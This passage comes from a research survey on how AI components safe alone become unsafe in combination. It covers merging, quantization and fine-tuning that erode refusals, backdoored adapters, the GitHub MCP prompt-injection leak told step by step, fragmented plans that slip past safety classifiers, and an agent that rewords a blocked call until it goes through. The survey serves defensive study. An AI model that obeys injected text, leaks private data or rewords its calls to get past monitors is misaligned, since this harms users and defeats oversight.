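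The number of possible combinations is a much bigger problem for a repository than for an integrator. A product that always runs the same three adapters has one combination to test. But if the harness chooses adapters for each request, even ten adapters allow 1,023 combinations. The integrator can then restrict the harness to a list of tested combinations, which is a deterministic control. A theorem about combined capabilities formalizes a similar problem with tools.

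### Merging that loses safety by accident

Merging can remove a safety function even when both parts were trained for safety. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, trained one copy of a small Gemma model to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, and another to refuse jailbreaks. Before merging, the first graded 77.0% of prompts correctly and the second refused 88.0% of jailbreaks. The models produced by four standard merging methods still refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks, but they graded at most 12.9% of prompts correctly, worse than random guessing.

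The two sets of weight changes were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they didn't oppose each other. But refusal training had changed each layer four to five times as much as grading training, so it dominated the merge. The refusal data was also much larger. When Choudhary and colleagues cut it to the same size as the grading data, three of the four methods still lost the grading skill. The fourth recovered some of it, reaching 20.0%, but then refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks. An integrator who tested only refusals would have approved most of these merges. The experiment covers one model with a billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

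A merge can also weaken refusals without removing them. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes "safety leakage", in which a merged model opens with a refusal but then gives part of the harmful procedure. A test that searches for phrases such as "I can't" would count these replies as refusals.

Some developers merge an instruction-trained model with its pretrained version, which can make its stated confidence more accurate. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that this lowered scores on a test of toxic language towards those of the pretrained model, while hazardous knowledge stayed about the same. The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk to the public, since anyone can already download the pretrained model. That may be true of someone looking for a dangerous model, but it doesn't help an integrator whose customers expect the instruction-trained model's behaviour.

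### Fine-tuning for harmless tasks

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on ten adversarial examples could undermine a model's safety training, and that harmless data could weaken it too. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found the same problem when they trained models for agent tasks on ordinary demonstrations of web browsing and coding. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B completed 22.4% of ordinary web tasks, up from 2.4%, but also 61.9% of harmful ones, up from 23.8%. Its refusal rate fell from 31.8% to 7.9%.

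Part of the increase in completed harmful tasks comes from greater skill. Qwen2.5 7B completed four times as many harmful web tasks after the training, even though its refusal rate rose from 3.2% to 12.7%. In the coding tests, however, refusals fell in all five models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which developers can fine-tune only through Google's service, refused 19.9% of harmful coding tasks before the training and about 3% after. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate fell only from 40.1% to 37.0%.

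The first few words of a reply seem to strongly affect whether a model refuses, because a model that has started a task tends to continue it. Before the training, every refusal that Llama gave in the web test began with "I cannot". The agent demonstrations teach a model to begin with an action instead, and after the training Llama gave high probability to words that start the task.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, substantially lowered the safety scores of 16 open and commercial models by training them on only 1,000 harmless examples. They formatted the examples specifically to disrupt refusals, so 1,000 ordinary customer-service conversations wouldn't necessarily have the same effect. Still, the result shows that a reviewer can't tell whether a training set is safe just by checking its contents for harmful material.

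### Compression

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with less precision. A 4-bit copy rounds every weight to one of 16 values and takes about a quarter of the space. Developers often check that such a copy still writes well and assume that it is still safe.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this assumption on 51 combinations of model and compression level, covering six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten combinations, refusals fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while the main quality score stayed about the same or improved. The worst case was a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points while its refusal rate fell by 68.2 points. Most of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. By one of Kadadekar's measures, a third 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed every model's refusal rate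 by less than three points.

Compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreaks, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at telling the two apart. By contrast, when Kaya forced each reply to begin with a few cooperative words, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. Human labels suggested an even larger difference.

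To find the cause, Kaya replaced the rounding errors with random changes of the same total size, which had almost no effect on average. Reversing the actual rounding errors reversed the effect, and doubling them made it larger. The effect depends on the exact rounding errors in each copy, so two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently. Kaya also found no shift with Q4_K_M in either model, which agrees with Kadadekar's results but doesn't guarantee the same for other models.

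An attacker can exploit compression in much the same way as merging. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) discusses earlier work on vulnerabilities that stay dormant in a full-precision model and appear only in its 4-bit copy. Even a thorough test of the original model would miss them.

### What retesting can find

An integrator has a practical reason to test the final version, apart from any legal duties that come with modifying a model. Retesting works well against Ding's attack, because the merged model answers ordinary harmful requests and a standard benchmark would reveal this. It works less well against a backdoor because, as *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) points out, a behavioural test finds a backdoor only if its prompts come close to the unknown trigger.

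In Kaya's tests, even an 8-bit copy, which barely changes the weights, changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts without clearly changing the overall rate, so a few different answers are weak evidence of a real difference in safety. Kaya recommends giving both versions the same prompts, comparing their overall rates, and running a nearly identical copy as a control. For an agent, the test should also include tool calls, since a model that refuses a request in chat may carry it out when it has tools.

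Kadadekar tried to reduce the amount of full testing needed with a quick screen that measures how much the wording of a model's refusals has changed. It flagged all ten dangerous copies for full testing and cleared 23 of the 45 compressed copies. But he had tuned the screen on the same 45 copies, and he says it needs recalibrating for other set-ups.

### Training that preserves or restores refusals

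Developers can also try to prevent the damage by removing the training examples that cause it. These examples often look harmless, so *Follow the Gradient* (2026) identifies them by their gradients, which describe how each example would change the model's weights. Training on the filtered data lowered the success of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22% and largely preserved the models' abilities. Filtering by gradients also worked better than asking a language model to pick out the bad examples.

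Restoring a model's safety after fine-tuning may take surprisingly little training. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report that training on a single safety example fully restored the safety of five fine-tuned models, as measured by the researchers' own tests, without making the models less useful. If one example can restore refusals and 1,000 harmless ones can remove them, those refusals may depend on a fairly shallow habit. Guo and colleagues interpret their result the same way.

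Hahm and colleagues have the harness write the first words of the agent's reply instead of changing the model's weights. Starting every reply with "I can't" made Llama refuse all the harmful web tasks, but its success on ordinary ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. They then had a language model propose 100 openings and chose the one that best balanced refusing harmful tasks with completing ordinary ones. On average, this raised refusals by 68.3% in web tasks and 44.6% in coding tasks, and lowered performance on ordinary tasks by 1.8%. The protection disappears if an integrator moves the model to a harness that doesn't add the opening.

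Li and colleagues tried a merging method that uses safety data to decide how much of each model to include. When they applied it to two of their altered models, it gave almost all the weight to one. An integrator using this method would avoid the full attack but end up with roughly one of the original models instead of a combination.

### Inspecting adapter weights

An integrator can examine an adapter's weights without running the model. The simplest checks look for faulty adapters. Aharon and colleagues checked whether each adapter was made for the exact model version in use and whether it changed the weights more than negligibly. Only six of 80 randomly chosen public adapters passed. One faulty adapter, made for Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1, accounted for nearly all of a 12-point difference in how much a merge damaged maths performance. The researchers say that a harmful adapter can pass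 both checks.

Other methods look for signs of harmful training. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports that simple measures of how much the weights changed perfectly separated backdoored from clean adapters in one group made for a small Qwen model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) also classifies adapters from their weights alone, but it assumes that attackers don't adapt to the detector. That is a large assumption, because published defences have fared badly once attackers adapted to them.

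For *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B and trained a classifier to recognize those that DPO had pushed towards bad behaviour. The classifier made no mistakes on 11 adapters held back for testing, but it failed on adapters made by a different method, which writes a direction from the model's activations into the weights. It rated every one of these as healthier than every harmful DPO adapter, even though they reduced the model's output to gibberish that a user would have noticed.

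Ding ran two existing tools on the colluding adapters one at a time. PEFTGuard, a classifier trained to detect backdoored adapters, labelled both as harmless, probably because its training data contained nothing similar. SafeLoRA compares an adapter's changes with the direction that separates a safety-trained model from one without safety training. The colluding adapters mostly scored between a harmless adapter and a harmful one, but those two scores were too close together to show whether the colluding adapters were harmful. An integrator could instead run such a tool on the merged sum B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, but would again have to inspect every combination separately.

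## Tools and subtasks that are safe alone and unsafe together

Unlike adapters, which combine inside a model's weights, tools combine through the agent, which can read something with one tool and send it with another. An integrator can therefore vet every tool, leave the model unchanged and still build an agent that leaks its user's files.

### The lethal trifecta

The software developer Simon Willison named the best-known combination of this kind in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An agent has the lethal trifecta if it can access private data, read content that an attacker may have written, and send information to the outside world.

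Data theft is much harder when an agent has only two of these three abilities: reading private data, reading text from outsiders, and sending data out. An agent that reads private files and strangers' web pages may still obey an injected instruction, but it can't send the data out. An agent that browses and posts but has no private data gives an attacker nothing to steal. An agent that emails private files but never reads outside text gives an attacker no way to instruct it. Checking tools only in pairs can therefore miss the danger, just as checking adapters in pairs can miss three that collude.

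The outside channel is easy to overlook. Willison points out that a tool can leak data by calling a web service, loading an image or showing the user a link to click. A single tool can also supply all three parts. An email tool does so if it can both read and send messages, because the inbox is full of private messages and strangers can write to it.

### The GitHub case, step by step

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) documents one such attack. Developers store code on GitHub in repositories, some public and some private. GitHub's official tool server lets an agent read and change repositories through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The researchers staged the attack on demonstration repositories.

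The account had a public repository containing a simple game, and several private ones. Posing as an outsider, the researchers filed an issue (GitHub's term for a bug report or suggestion) in the public repository. In it, they complained that the project's author wasn't well known and asked for a chapter about the author, based on all of the author's repositories. Willison quotes part of the issue in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. Then, as the account's owner, the researchers asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the hostile issue along with the others and followed its instructions. It opened the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can read when the repository is public. The pull request revealed the name of a private project, a plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

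Almost every part worked as designed. GitHub lets strangers file issues on public repositories. The tool server returned the issues that the agent requested, and it could open the private repositories because it ran with the owner's permissions. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* reports that the attack used no bug in the server. The permission check in Claude Desktop, the harness in the demonstration, also worked. By default it prompts the user to confirm each tool call, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The model failed by following an instruction in untrusted text. Training like Meta SecAlign's makes this rarer but doesn't rule it out.

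Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub can't solve the problem on its own by changing the server. It proposes a rule that blocks an agent from working with a second repository in the same session. The rule is deterministic, so it would have stopped the attack whatever the model did. It would also stop an owner from using the agent to copy a function from one repository to another. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, but an integrator could write the same rule without it.

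Suppliers have fixed most of the similar cases that Willison has collected since 2023, usually by closing the channel the data left through, but they can do this only within their own products. When a user connects an email tool from one company to a browser tool from another, neither company controls the combination, so Willison advises users to avoid combining all three parts. He distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because he considers that a failing grade in web security.

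The same pattern has appeared in newer products. Later in 2025, Willison described an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Instructions in one-pixel type on a web page led the Gemini model to collect credentials and code, then send them out by opening a malicious site in a browser.

The trifecta is a rule of thumb for data theft, so an integrator needs other rules for other harms. For example, an agent that reads untrusted text and can delete files can cause damage without access to private data or an outside channel.

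### Spera's theorem

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) expresses this kind of reasoning in general mathematical terms. A capability is anything a system can do, such as querying a database or booking a flight. A rule S → T adds every capability in the set T, but only when the system already has every capability in the set S. Mathematicians call a collection of such rules a directed hypergraph. Each edge in an ordinary graph joins one point to one other point, so it can only express a rule with a single condition.

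The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is A plus every capability that the rules let a system gain from it. Computing it means applying every rule whose conditions the current set meets, adding the results, and repeating until nothing new appears. In Spera's example, a travel assistant starts with the ability to understand the user's request and read the user's profile. Understanding the request lets it search for flights and hotels. The two searches and the profile together let it optimize prices. After five rounds, the assistant has all 12 capabilities in the example, including selling a discounted package.

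Now let F be the set of forbidden capabilities. A set A is safe if its closure contains none of them:

cl(A) ∩ F = ∅

The theorem states that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The proof needs only two harmless capabilities, u₁ and u₂, one forbidden capability, f, and one rule, {u₁, u₂} → {f}. By itself, neither u₁ nor u₂ can fire the rule, but together they can:

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

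cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

So {u₁} and {u₂} are both safe, and {u₁, u₂} is not.

This failure can occur only if some rule has at least two conditions. If every rule had just one, each capability in the closure would follow from a single starting capability through a chain of rules. Then cl(A ∪ B) would equal cl(A) ∪ cl(B), and two safe sets would stay safe together. An integrator who could show that no rule has more than one condition could therefore rely on separate tests.

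The lethal trifecta fits the model as a rule with three conditions:

{private data, untrusted content, outside channel} → {data theft}

The three conditions form a minimal unsafe set, meaning that removing any one of them makes the set safe. A system is unsafe exactly when its capabilities include at least one minimal unsafe set. An integrator with fifty tools can therefore label each tool with the conditions it supplies and check a single rule, instead of checking all 19,600 triples of tools.

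### How far the theorem reaches

Spera concedes that the mathematics isn't new. Logicians have studied rules of this form since the 1970s, and security engineers have long known that an attacker can combine small permissions into a large one. Spera's claimed contribution is to apply the mathematics to AI agents and provide methods for checking them. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the methods, so Spera has a commercial interest in persuading readers that they need such checks.

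The theorem proves that safe parts can form an unsafe system, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Spera argues that testing parts separately and then joining them gives no formal guarantee of safety. That is true without further assumptions, but an integrator can sometimes restore a guarantee by adding them, as with single-condition rules or the information-flow property called noninterference.

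The model also leaves out protections. Its rules only add capabilities, so removing a part can never make a system more dangerous. In a real agent, the removed part might be the guard model or the step that asks for the user's approval. The closure contains everything the rules make possible, however unlikely. Someone also has to write those rules, and an integrator who doesn't know that loading an image can leak data will leave out the rule for it.

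One of the paper's further results appears to be wrong. Spera claims that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would mean that a fast method probably doesn't exist. But the paper's own closure algorithm provides one. It can check that the closure of the whole set contains something forbidden, and that the closure no longer does when any one member is left out. Listing every minimal unsafe set can still take very long because there may be enormously many. The main theorem doesn't depend on the coNP-completeness claim.

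Spera analyzed 900 recorded tool sequences from two public benchmarks to find out how common joint conditions are. In 42.6% of them, at least one step depended on two or more earlier capabilities together. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

These figures show only that the condition for Spera's counterexample is common in ordinary work, not how often it leads to harm. A step that needs both a flight search and a hotel search to price a package counts as a joint dependency, although nothing about it is forbidden. A system with such dependencies in every task might never do damage, even though a single one could be enough to expose a customer database. An automatic rule found the dependencies in ToolBench. Two people checked a tenth of the sample and mostly agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81). Spera planned to repeat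 the count on two other benchmarks but had not yet done so.

### Plans whose steps all look routine

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) measured policy violations directly in a small study, *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*. The attacker is an employee with ordinary access who sends one request to an orchestrator, a model that splits requests into subtasks for other agents. In one scenario, the employee asks for a live feed of customer account data that board members can view on their own devices. The orchestrator plans to extract the records, reformat them and publish them to an outside service. Each subtask is routine, but together they put personal data on an external site without the approval that company policy requires. Hardening a model against prompt injection does not prevent this attack, because every instruction comes from the user.

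The main experiment had 14 scenarios from finance, information security and human resources. The open model gpt-oss-20b wrote the requests and planned three subtasks for each. In ten scenarios (71%), the plan counted as a policy violation. Ahad and colleagues state in their summary that every subtask passed six families of classifiers, but their detailed results do not fully match that claim.

| Classifier | Flagged in attack scenarios | Flagged in harmless scenarios |
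|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (first version) | 0 of 42 subtasks | 0 of 24 subtasks |
| KoalaAI Text-Moderation | 0 of 42 subtasks | 0 of 24 subtasks |
| ToxBERT | 0 of 42 subtasks | 0 of 24 subtasks |
| Aegis | 0 of 42 subtasks | 0 of 24 subtasks |
| WildGuard | 16 of 42 subtasks | 7 of 24 subtasks |
| PromptGuard (first version) | 11 of 14 whole plans | 8 of 8 whole plans |

Only the first two classifiers determined whether a subtask passed. WildGuard and PromptGuard did raise alarms, but they couldn't distinguish the violating plans from harmless ones, and PromptGuard flagged every harmless plan.

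Some of these failures may come from using the wrong kind of filter. Several of the classifiers look for toxic or dangerous content, which a breach of a data-sharing policy needn't contain. Ahad and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to score each subtask alone against the company's policy. In 12 of the 14 scenarios, at least one subtask scored 4 out of 5 for violation, the same score they required of a whole plan. They conclude that the violation is visible in the individual steps and that the classifiers miss it because they react to surface wording.

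This undercuts their claim that no improved subtask classifier could close the gap. The proof defines a fragmentation score:

FS = 1 − (highest score that any classifier gives any subtask)

A plan gets past classifiers with a blocking threshold τ exactly when FS > 1 − τ. This condition only restates that the scores stay below τ. A better classifier that knows the company's policy could still give the subtask a higher score.

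The 71% also depends on two model judges. Llama 3.1 8B gave all 14 plans a high violation score, but it gave similarly high scores to five of 14 requests rewritten to comply with the policy. Mistral 7B, which had to quote the clause a plan violated, labeled ten plans unsafe and the other four uncertain. One of the ten is a human-resources plan whose violation, according to the researchers, is visible in a single subtask.

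Fourteen scenarios are too few to estimate a precise rate. Ten out of 14 would fit a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 88%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of office requests, which they aren't. Requests that the researchers wrote themselves produced violations in only 44% of cases. A smaller planning model produced them in 36%, partly because it failed to make a plan in five scenarios. Prompted models played the agents, so the result also needs confirmation in a working product.

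A larger set of attacks also suggests that routine wording helps harmful sequences succeed. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *AGATE*, ran attacks on two agent harnesses without their own defence. In 46 runs where the material openly described an attack, the agents carried it out 12 times and refused 24 times. In 52 runs where the attack came through ordinary-looking instructions and files, they carried it out 23 times and refused nine times. The two groups contained different attacks, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

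### Measuring the danger of a combination

A benchmark that always gives the agent the same tools can't show whether the danger comes from one tool or from a combination of tools. *Unsafe Only in Combination* introduces CCL-Bench, which turns existing security tests into matched variants with different combinations of capabilities. Researchers can then estimate how much extra risk arises when untrusted text, private data and an outside channel occur together.

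A standard statistical measure of a three-way interaction illustrates the idea. Let r be the attack success rate when the agent has the listed ingredients a, b and c:

interaction = r(abc) − r(ab) − r(ac) − r(bc) + r(a) + r(b) + r(c) − r(none)

If attacks succeed 30% of the time with all three ingredients and never with fewer, the interaction is 30 percentage points. Testing one or two ingredients at a time would not reveal it.

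The same work proposes a defence called CAPSPLIT-IB. It represents dangerous combinations as rules with several conditions, like Spera's, but gives each a weight. When a proposed tool call would complete a dangerous combination, the defence looks for the smallest change that makes the call acceptable. Across tasks from AgentDojo, InjecAgent and AgentDyn, it reduced the attack success rate from 27.03% to 1.18%. It also kept agents more useful on context-dependent tasks than defences that track data flows did.

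In its abstract, *Unsafe Only in Combination* reports a reduction of about 96%, but gives no sample size or results for attackers who adapt to the defence. Meta SecAlign achieved comparably low rates on AgentDojo before adaptive attacks broke it. CAPSPLIT-IB may hold up better because its design is different, but the aggregate figure doesn't show whether it would.

### Who asked, and for what purpose

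A list of forbidden combinations will also block legitimate work. An accountant's agent may need to read an invoice from outside, look up a private account and email the supplier, which requires all three parts of the trifecta. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, argue that the same action can be an attack or a normal service depending on its context. For example, an agent that deletes a file may be doing what the owner asked or following malicious instructions from a web page.

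They define four properties and illustrate them with a cooking assistant:

- Task alignment means that the agent's work as a whole serves an allowed goal of the user. An assistant that should order ingredients but adds a new pan to the basket has drifted from its task.
- Action alignment means that each individual action serves that goal. An assistant that turns on the microphone to listen for food preferences fails this test, even if it still suggests recipes.
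- Source authorization means that the agent takes orders only from authenticated sources. If text on a recipe site tells the assistant which of the user's payment cards to charge, the order comes from the wrong source, although buying ingredients is part of the job.
- Data isolation means that information flows only where permissions allow. An assistant that mentions one user's grocery budget to another violates it.

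Siu and colleagues combine the properties into a formal test. An action a is secure if all four conditions hold:

1. o ∈ O and H_Tr(Tr, o) = 1
2. H_a(a, Tr, o) = 1
3. for every source s of an instruction behind a: s ∈ S_auth or H_a(a, Tr, o) = 1
4. for every source s of the data and every destination s′: (s, s′) ∈ R

Here o is the user's goal, O is the set of allowed goals, and Tr is the record of the agent's steps so far. H_Tr equals 1 when the record serves the goal, and H_a equals 1 when the new action does. S_auth is the set of authenticated sources, and R lists the permitted information flows.

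The third condition contains an exception so that an agent can follow a recipe's instruction to bake at a certain temperature. But the exception applies whenever H_a equals 1, which the second condition already requires, so the third condition never excludes anything that the second allows. In the payment-card example, Siu and colleagues set H_a to 1 and call the purchase a violation, yet their formula would allow it. A working version would have to distinguish choices that an agent may take from a recipe, such as the oven temperature, from those that are the user's to make, such as which card to use.

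The functions in the formula are idealised, because nobody has a reliable way to determine which sentence in a long input caused a model's action, or whether the action serves the user's purpose. The framework is still useful for finding gaps in a defence. For example, a filter that reads only the text "delete the file" has no information about who requested the deletion, and training it on similar text won't supply that information.

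Permissions can also combine in an unsafe way. Suppose an employee who isn't allowed to see salaries asks an agent to list them from the personnel database. If the agent uses its own permission instead of the employee's, it can reveal the salaries. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. Separate tests of the login system and the database could both pass, because the employee is authenticated and the agent is allowed to open the database.

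### Harm that builds up across sessions

Working agents often start a task with information already in memory. Siu and colleagues note that benchmarks usually reset the agent's context between tasks, so they can't detect a leak that begins in one user's session and ends in another's.

*LLM Agentic System Safety Requires Hybrid Alignment* considers a user who collects dangerous knowledge a little at a time. A model may be able to recognize which pieces of information would together help someone make a weapon, but it has no access to what the user obtained in earlier sessions. The memory system stores that history but can't interpret it. As a result, the agent helps to build the weapon even though each part does its job correctly.

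The proposed remedy is to train the model to check stored records before it answers and to design the memory to supply the relevant ones. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. The remedy is also limited in practice, because a user can save the answers and return under another account, keeping what Spera calls capabilities even if the agent no longer has a record of them.

False claims of authority can also persist in an agent's memory. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a memory file contained a false statement that the user had given standing approval for refunds. The task told the agent to issue two refunds if such an approval existed and to ask the user otherwise. An agent that trusts its memory could follow this instruction exactly and still issue refunds that nobody had approved.

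### Checking the plan or tracking the data

One remedy is to check a whole plan before any part of it runs, so that the check can cover what the subtasks would achieve together. Ahad and colleagues use the Mistral 7B judge from their experiment for this. When they instead applied LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck to one subtask at a time, it approved all of them because each served the user's request, which was itself harmful.

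The plan judge caught all ten confirmed attacks, but this result is circular because a plan counted as a confirmed attack only if the same judge had called it unsafe. The judge also raised no false alarms on eight harmless plans, which are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A judge that wrongly flagged 30% of harmless plans would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the eight.

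Better evidence comes from a set of fixed data-flow rules, which played no part in defining success. The rules flag, for example, plans that retrieve records in bulk and later send them to an external address. They flagged nine of the ten confirmed attacks and none of the harmless plans. The rules work by matching keywords, and they missed the tenth attack because the plan's wording didn't match.

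Plan checks also require the agent to choose its steps in advance. The GitHub agent chose each step after reading the result of the previous one. Before it started, the only plan it could have submitted was to read the open issues, which any judge should approve.

The alternative is to record where data comes from and check it whenever a tool is about to use it. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, attach to each piece of data a list of the places it may go. When a tool combines several pieces, the result may go only where all of them were allowed:

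allowed(output) = allowed(input₁) ∩ allowed(input₂)

Suppose a confidential report may go only to the user's screen or an internal drive, and a public web page may go anywhere. A summary of both may then go only to the screen or the drive, and the harness blocks an attempt to email it outside. Without this rule, an agent could read the report, summarize it and email the summary outside while passing every permission check. Jiang and colleagues call this failure permission laundering. They claim protection only for data movements their software can observe, and only if the tool descriptions are trustworthy. CaMeL builds on related ideas to offer a stronger guarantee.

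AGATE, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, makes two separate checks before a tool call runs. The first is whether someone with authority allowed the action. Authority comes only from the operator's settings or from an approval that the harness recorded, so a sentence in a document or a memory file can't grant it. Each approval covers one exact set of arguments and by default expires after 30 minutes or three uses. In the refund test, with no tools approved in advance, AGATE denied the refund call.

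Second, AGATE checks where the data came from. It stores fingerprints of short stretches of text from files, web pages and tool results, then searches for matches in the data that a call would send out. In one scenario, the agent follows an instruction in a maintenance guide to copy a "deployment check" value, which is really a password for the server, from a file into a DNS record, part of the internet's public address system. Reading a file and updating a record are both routine, and agents on both harnesses copied the test value into the record when AGATE was off. AGATE's rules could match the value and block the call, but this is based on the researchers' analysis of the design, since they hadn't run the case with AGATE on.

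An agent can get past text matching by rewording its call. In a mailbox test, AGATE blocked a call to delete messages permanently because the data check found a match. The agent rewrote the arguments and called the simulated deletion tool again, and the call went through. AGATE also denied calls in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, eight times in total. Zhang and colleagues attribute five of these denials to legitimate reuse of text, two to mistaken matches on file names and one to a correct application of the policy. They didn't measure how many tasks failed as a result.

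Provenance tracking works better than a plan check against the GitHub attack, since a rule could stop text from a private repository from entering a public one. It works less well against a user who assembles a weapon recipe from public facts, because every fact comes from a permitted source and goes to a permitted reader. Stopping that user requires judging what the facts mean together. An integrator may therefore want both checks, and Ahad and colleagues also recommend running fixed data-flow rules before a model checks the plan.

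Neither approach has yet passed the most important test for split-up attacks, which is whether a defence reaches the same verdict however an attacker divides the same harm into steps. Zhang and colleagues call this property decomposition invariance. To test it, researchers would have to keep the harmful outcome and the policy fixed while varying the number, order and wording of the steps, including steps in different sessions. Zhang and colleagues list this experiment as future work.

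## Groups of agents that fail together

The GitHub agent read the issues and acted on them by itself. Developers also split such work among several agents, each with its own instructions and tools. For the email request in the first section, one agent could read the inbox, another could search the files and a third could send the reply. An orchestrator would assign the work and decide which agent acts next. Each agent may have passed its own tests, but those tests don't cover what the agents send one another.

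### Messages, memory, votes and authority

Messages between agents may not show where their text originally came from. Suppose the colleague's email contains a hidden instruction. The inbox agent summarizes the email and passes the instruction to the orchestrator in its summary. If the harness labels that summary as trusted, even a hardened model like Meta SecAlign offers little protection.

Shared memory makes an error last. If the inbox agent copies a false claim from an email into notes that all the agents read, deleting the email doesn't remove the note or anything the other agents have since written because of it.

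Voting can make a group more reliable than its members. Suppose seven agents judge whether a payment is legitimate, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a majority is wrong is

Σ_{k=4}^{7} C(7, k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(7−k) ≈ 0.27%

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from seven. But if all seven rely on the same forged invoice, they may all be wrong together, and the chance rises back to 10%.

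Some members may also be malicious. Classical methods for reaching agreement among computers that may lie, known as Byzantine fault tolerance, give a guarantee only if

f < n/3

where f is the number of malicious members and n is the size of the group. A group of seven can therefore tolerate two malicious members but not three. If agents can create new agents, an attacker can change both numbers. Two malicious members in seven satisfy the condition, but three in eight don't, so one extra copy of a malicious agent is enough to void the guarantee.

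Delegation between agents can recreate the confused deputy problem, because it lets one agent use another's permissions. The file agent can't send email, but it can ask the orchestrator to have the mail agent send it. If the mail agent checks only that a request came from the orchestrator, anyone who can influence the file agent can use the mail agent's permissions.

### Four effects and how to tell them apart

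A successful attack on a group of agents doesn't show that the group made any difference, since the same attack might have worked on one agent. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of agent groups with this problem in mind. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review in computer security) counts two or more participants as a group if each can be addressed separately and their outputs can affect one another, even if they all run the same model.

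The review distinguishes four effects, mostly by what happens when researchers remove the interaction between agents. Let r₁ be the rate of harm when the agents interact and r₀ the rate when they don't.

| Effect | Without the interaction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited from one agent | About the same harm (r₁ ≈ r₀) | A browsing agent obeys a hidden instruction that it would also have obeyed alone |
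| Amplified by interaction | Less harm (r₁ > r₀ > 0) | An injected instruction copies itself into messages to other agents |
| Created by composition | No harm (r₁ > 0, r₀ = 0) | Two harmless prompt fragments form a harmful instruction when they meet |
| Definable only for a group | The comparison has no meaning | Agents secretly coordinate their votes |

Amplification can also mean that harm reaches more agents, lasts longer or gains more authority, so a complete comparison needs more than one rate. Yang and colleagues single out one experiment on effects created by composition, *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks*, which tested prompt fragments separately and together. Spera's theorem proves that such effects are possible, and the study of office requests split into routine subtasks looked for them in practice.

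The removal test doesn't work for collusion, because a lone agent has no one to collude with. Researchers have to keep the group and change the relation they are studying, for instance by blocking some communication links or changing the voting procedure.

The test is hard to run fairly because merging three agents into one changes several things at once. The merged agent has all three sets of tools and sees all the text, and the attacker may have fewer chances to get through. A fair comparison would hold the model, the tools and the number of attempts constant. The review advises changing one feature of the system at a time where possible and reporting any others that change with it.

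### What the audit found missing

Yang and colleagues separately audited the 44 of the 197 works that mainly evaluate the security of agent groups. Twenty-one of these study an effect that a single agent could also show, but only six of the 21 ran a single agent for comparison. Thirty-six, including some of the same works, study something that cannot occur with a single agent, and only 12 of the 36 varied the relation they studied. Most of this literature therefore shows that attacks on groups can succeed, but not how much the group contributed.

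Attack success rates are also hard to compare. Thirteen of the works calculated one, but they defined success differently and counted different things, so 60% in one benchmark may not mean the same as 60% in another. A single rate for the whole system doesn't show whether a failed attack ended at the first agent or passed through several before a defence stopped it.

Twenty works recorded everything the agents did, but only one of them reported an explicit map of which events depended on which. A full record may show that one agent received a false message and another later ran a tool, without showing that the message led to the tool call. To establish the cause, researchers would have to replay the run without the message.

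Only 18 of the 44 works gave an exact number of agents. In 42, the membership was fixed from the start, and the other two let agents create new ones only under a single administrator. These results provide little evidence about an agent that deals with strangers' agents on the internet, where members join and leave.

### A false error message in a chain of agents

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested whether a hostile web page or file could get a group of agents to run an attacker's program. When the user asks the group to open the page, the agent that reads it finds what looks like an error message saying that the content is available only by running some code. The reading agent passes this on, and the orchestrator takes it for a genuine status report and tells the agent that runs code to proceed. The attack exploits the orchestrator's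 useful ability to find another way when a step fails.

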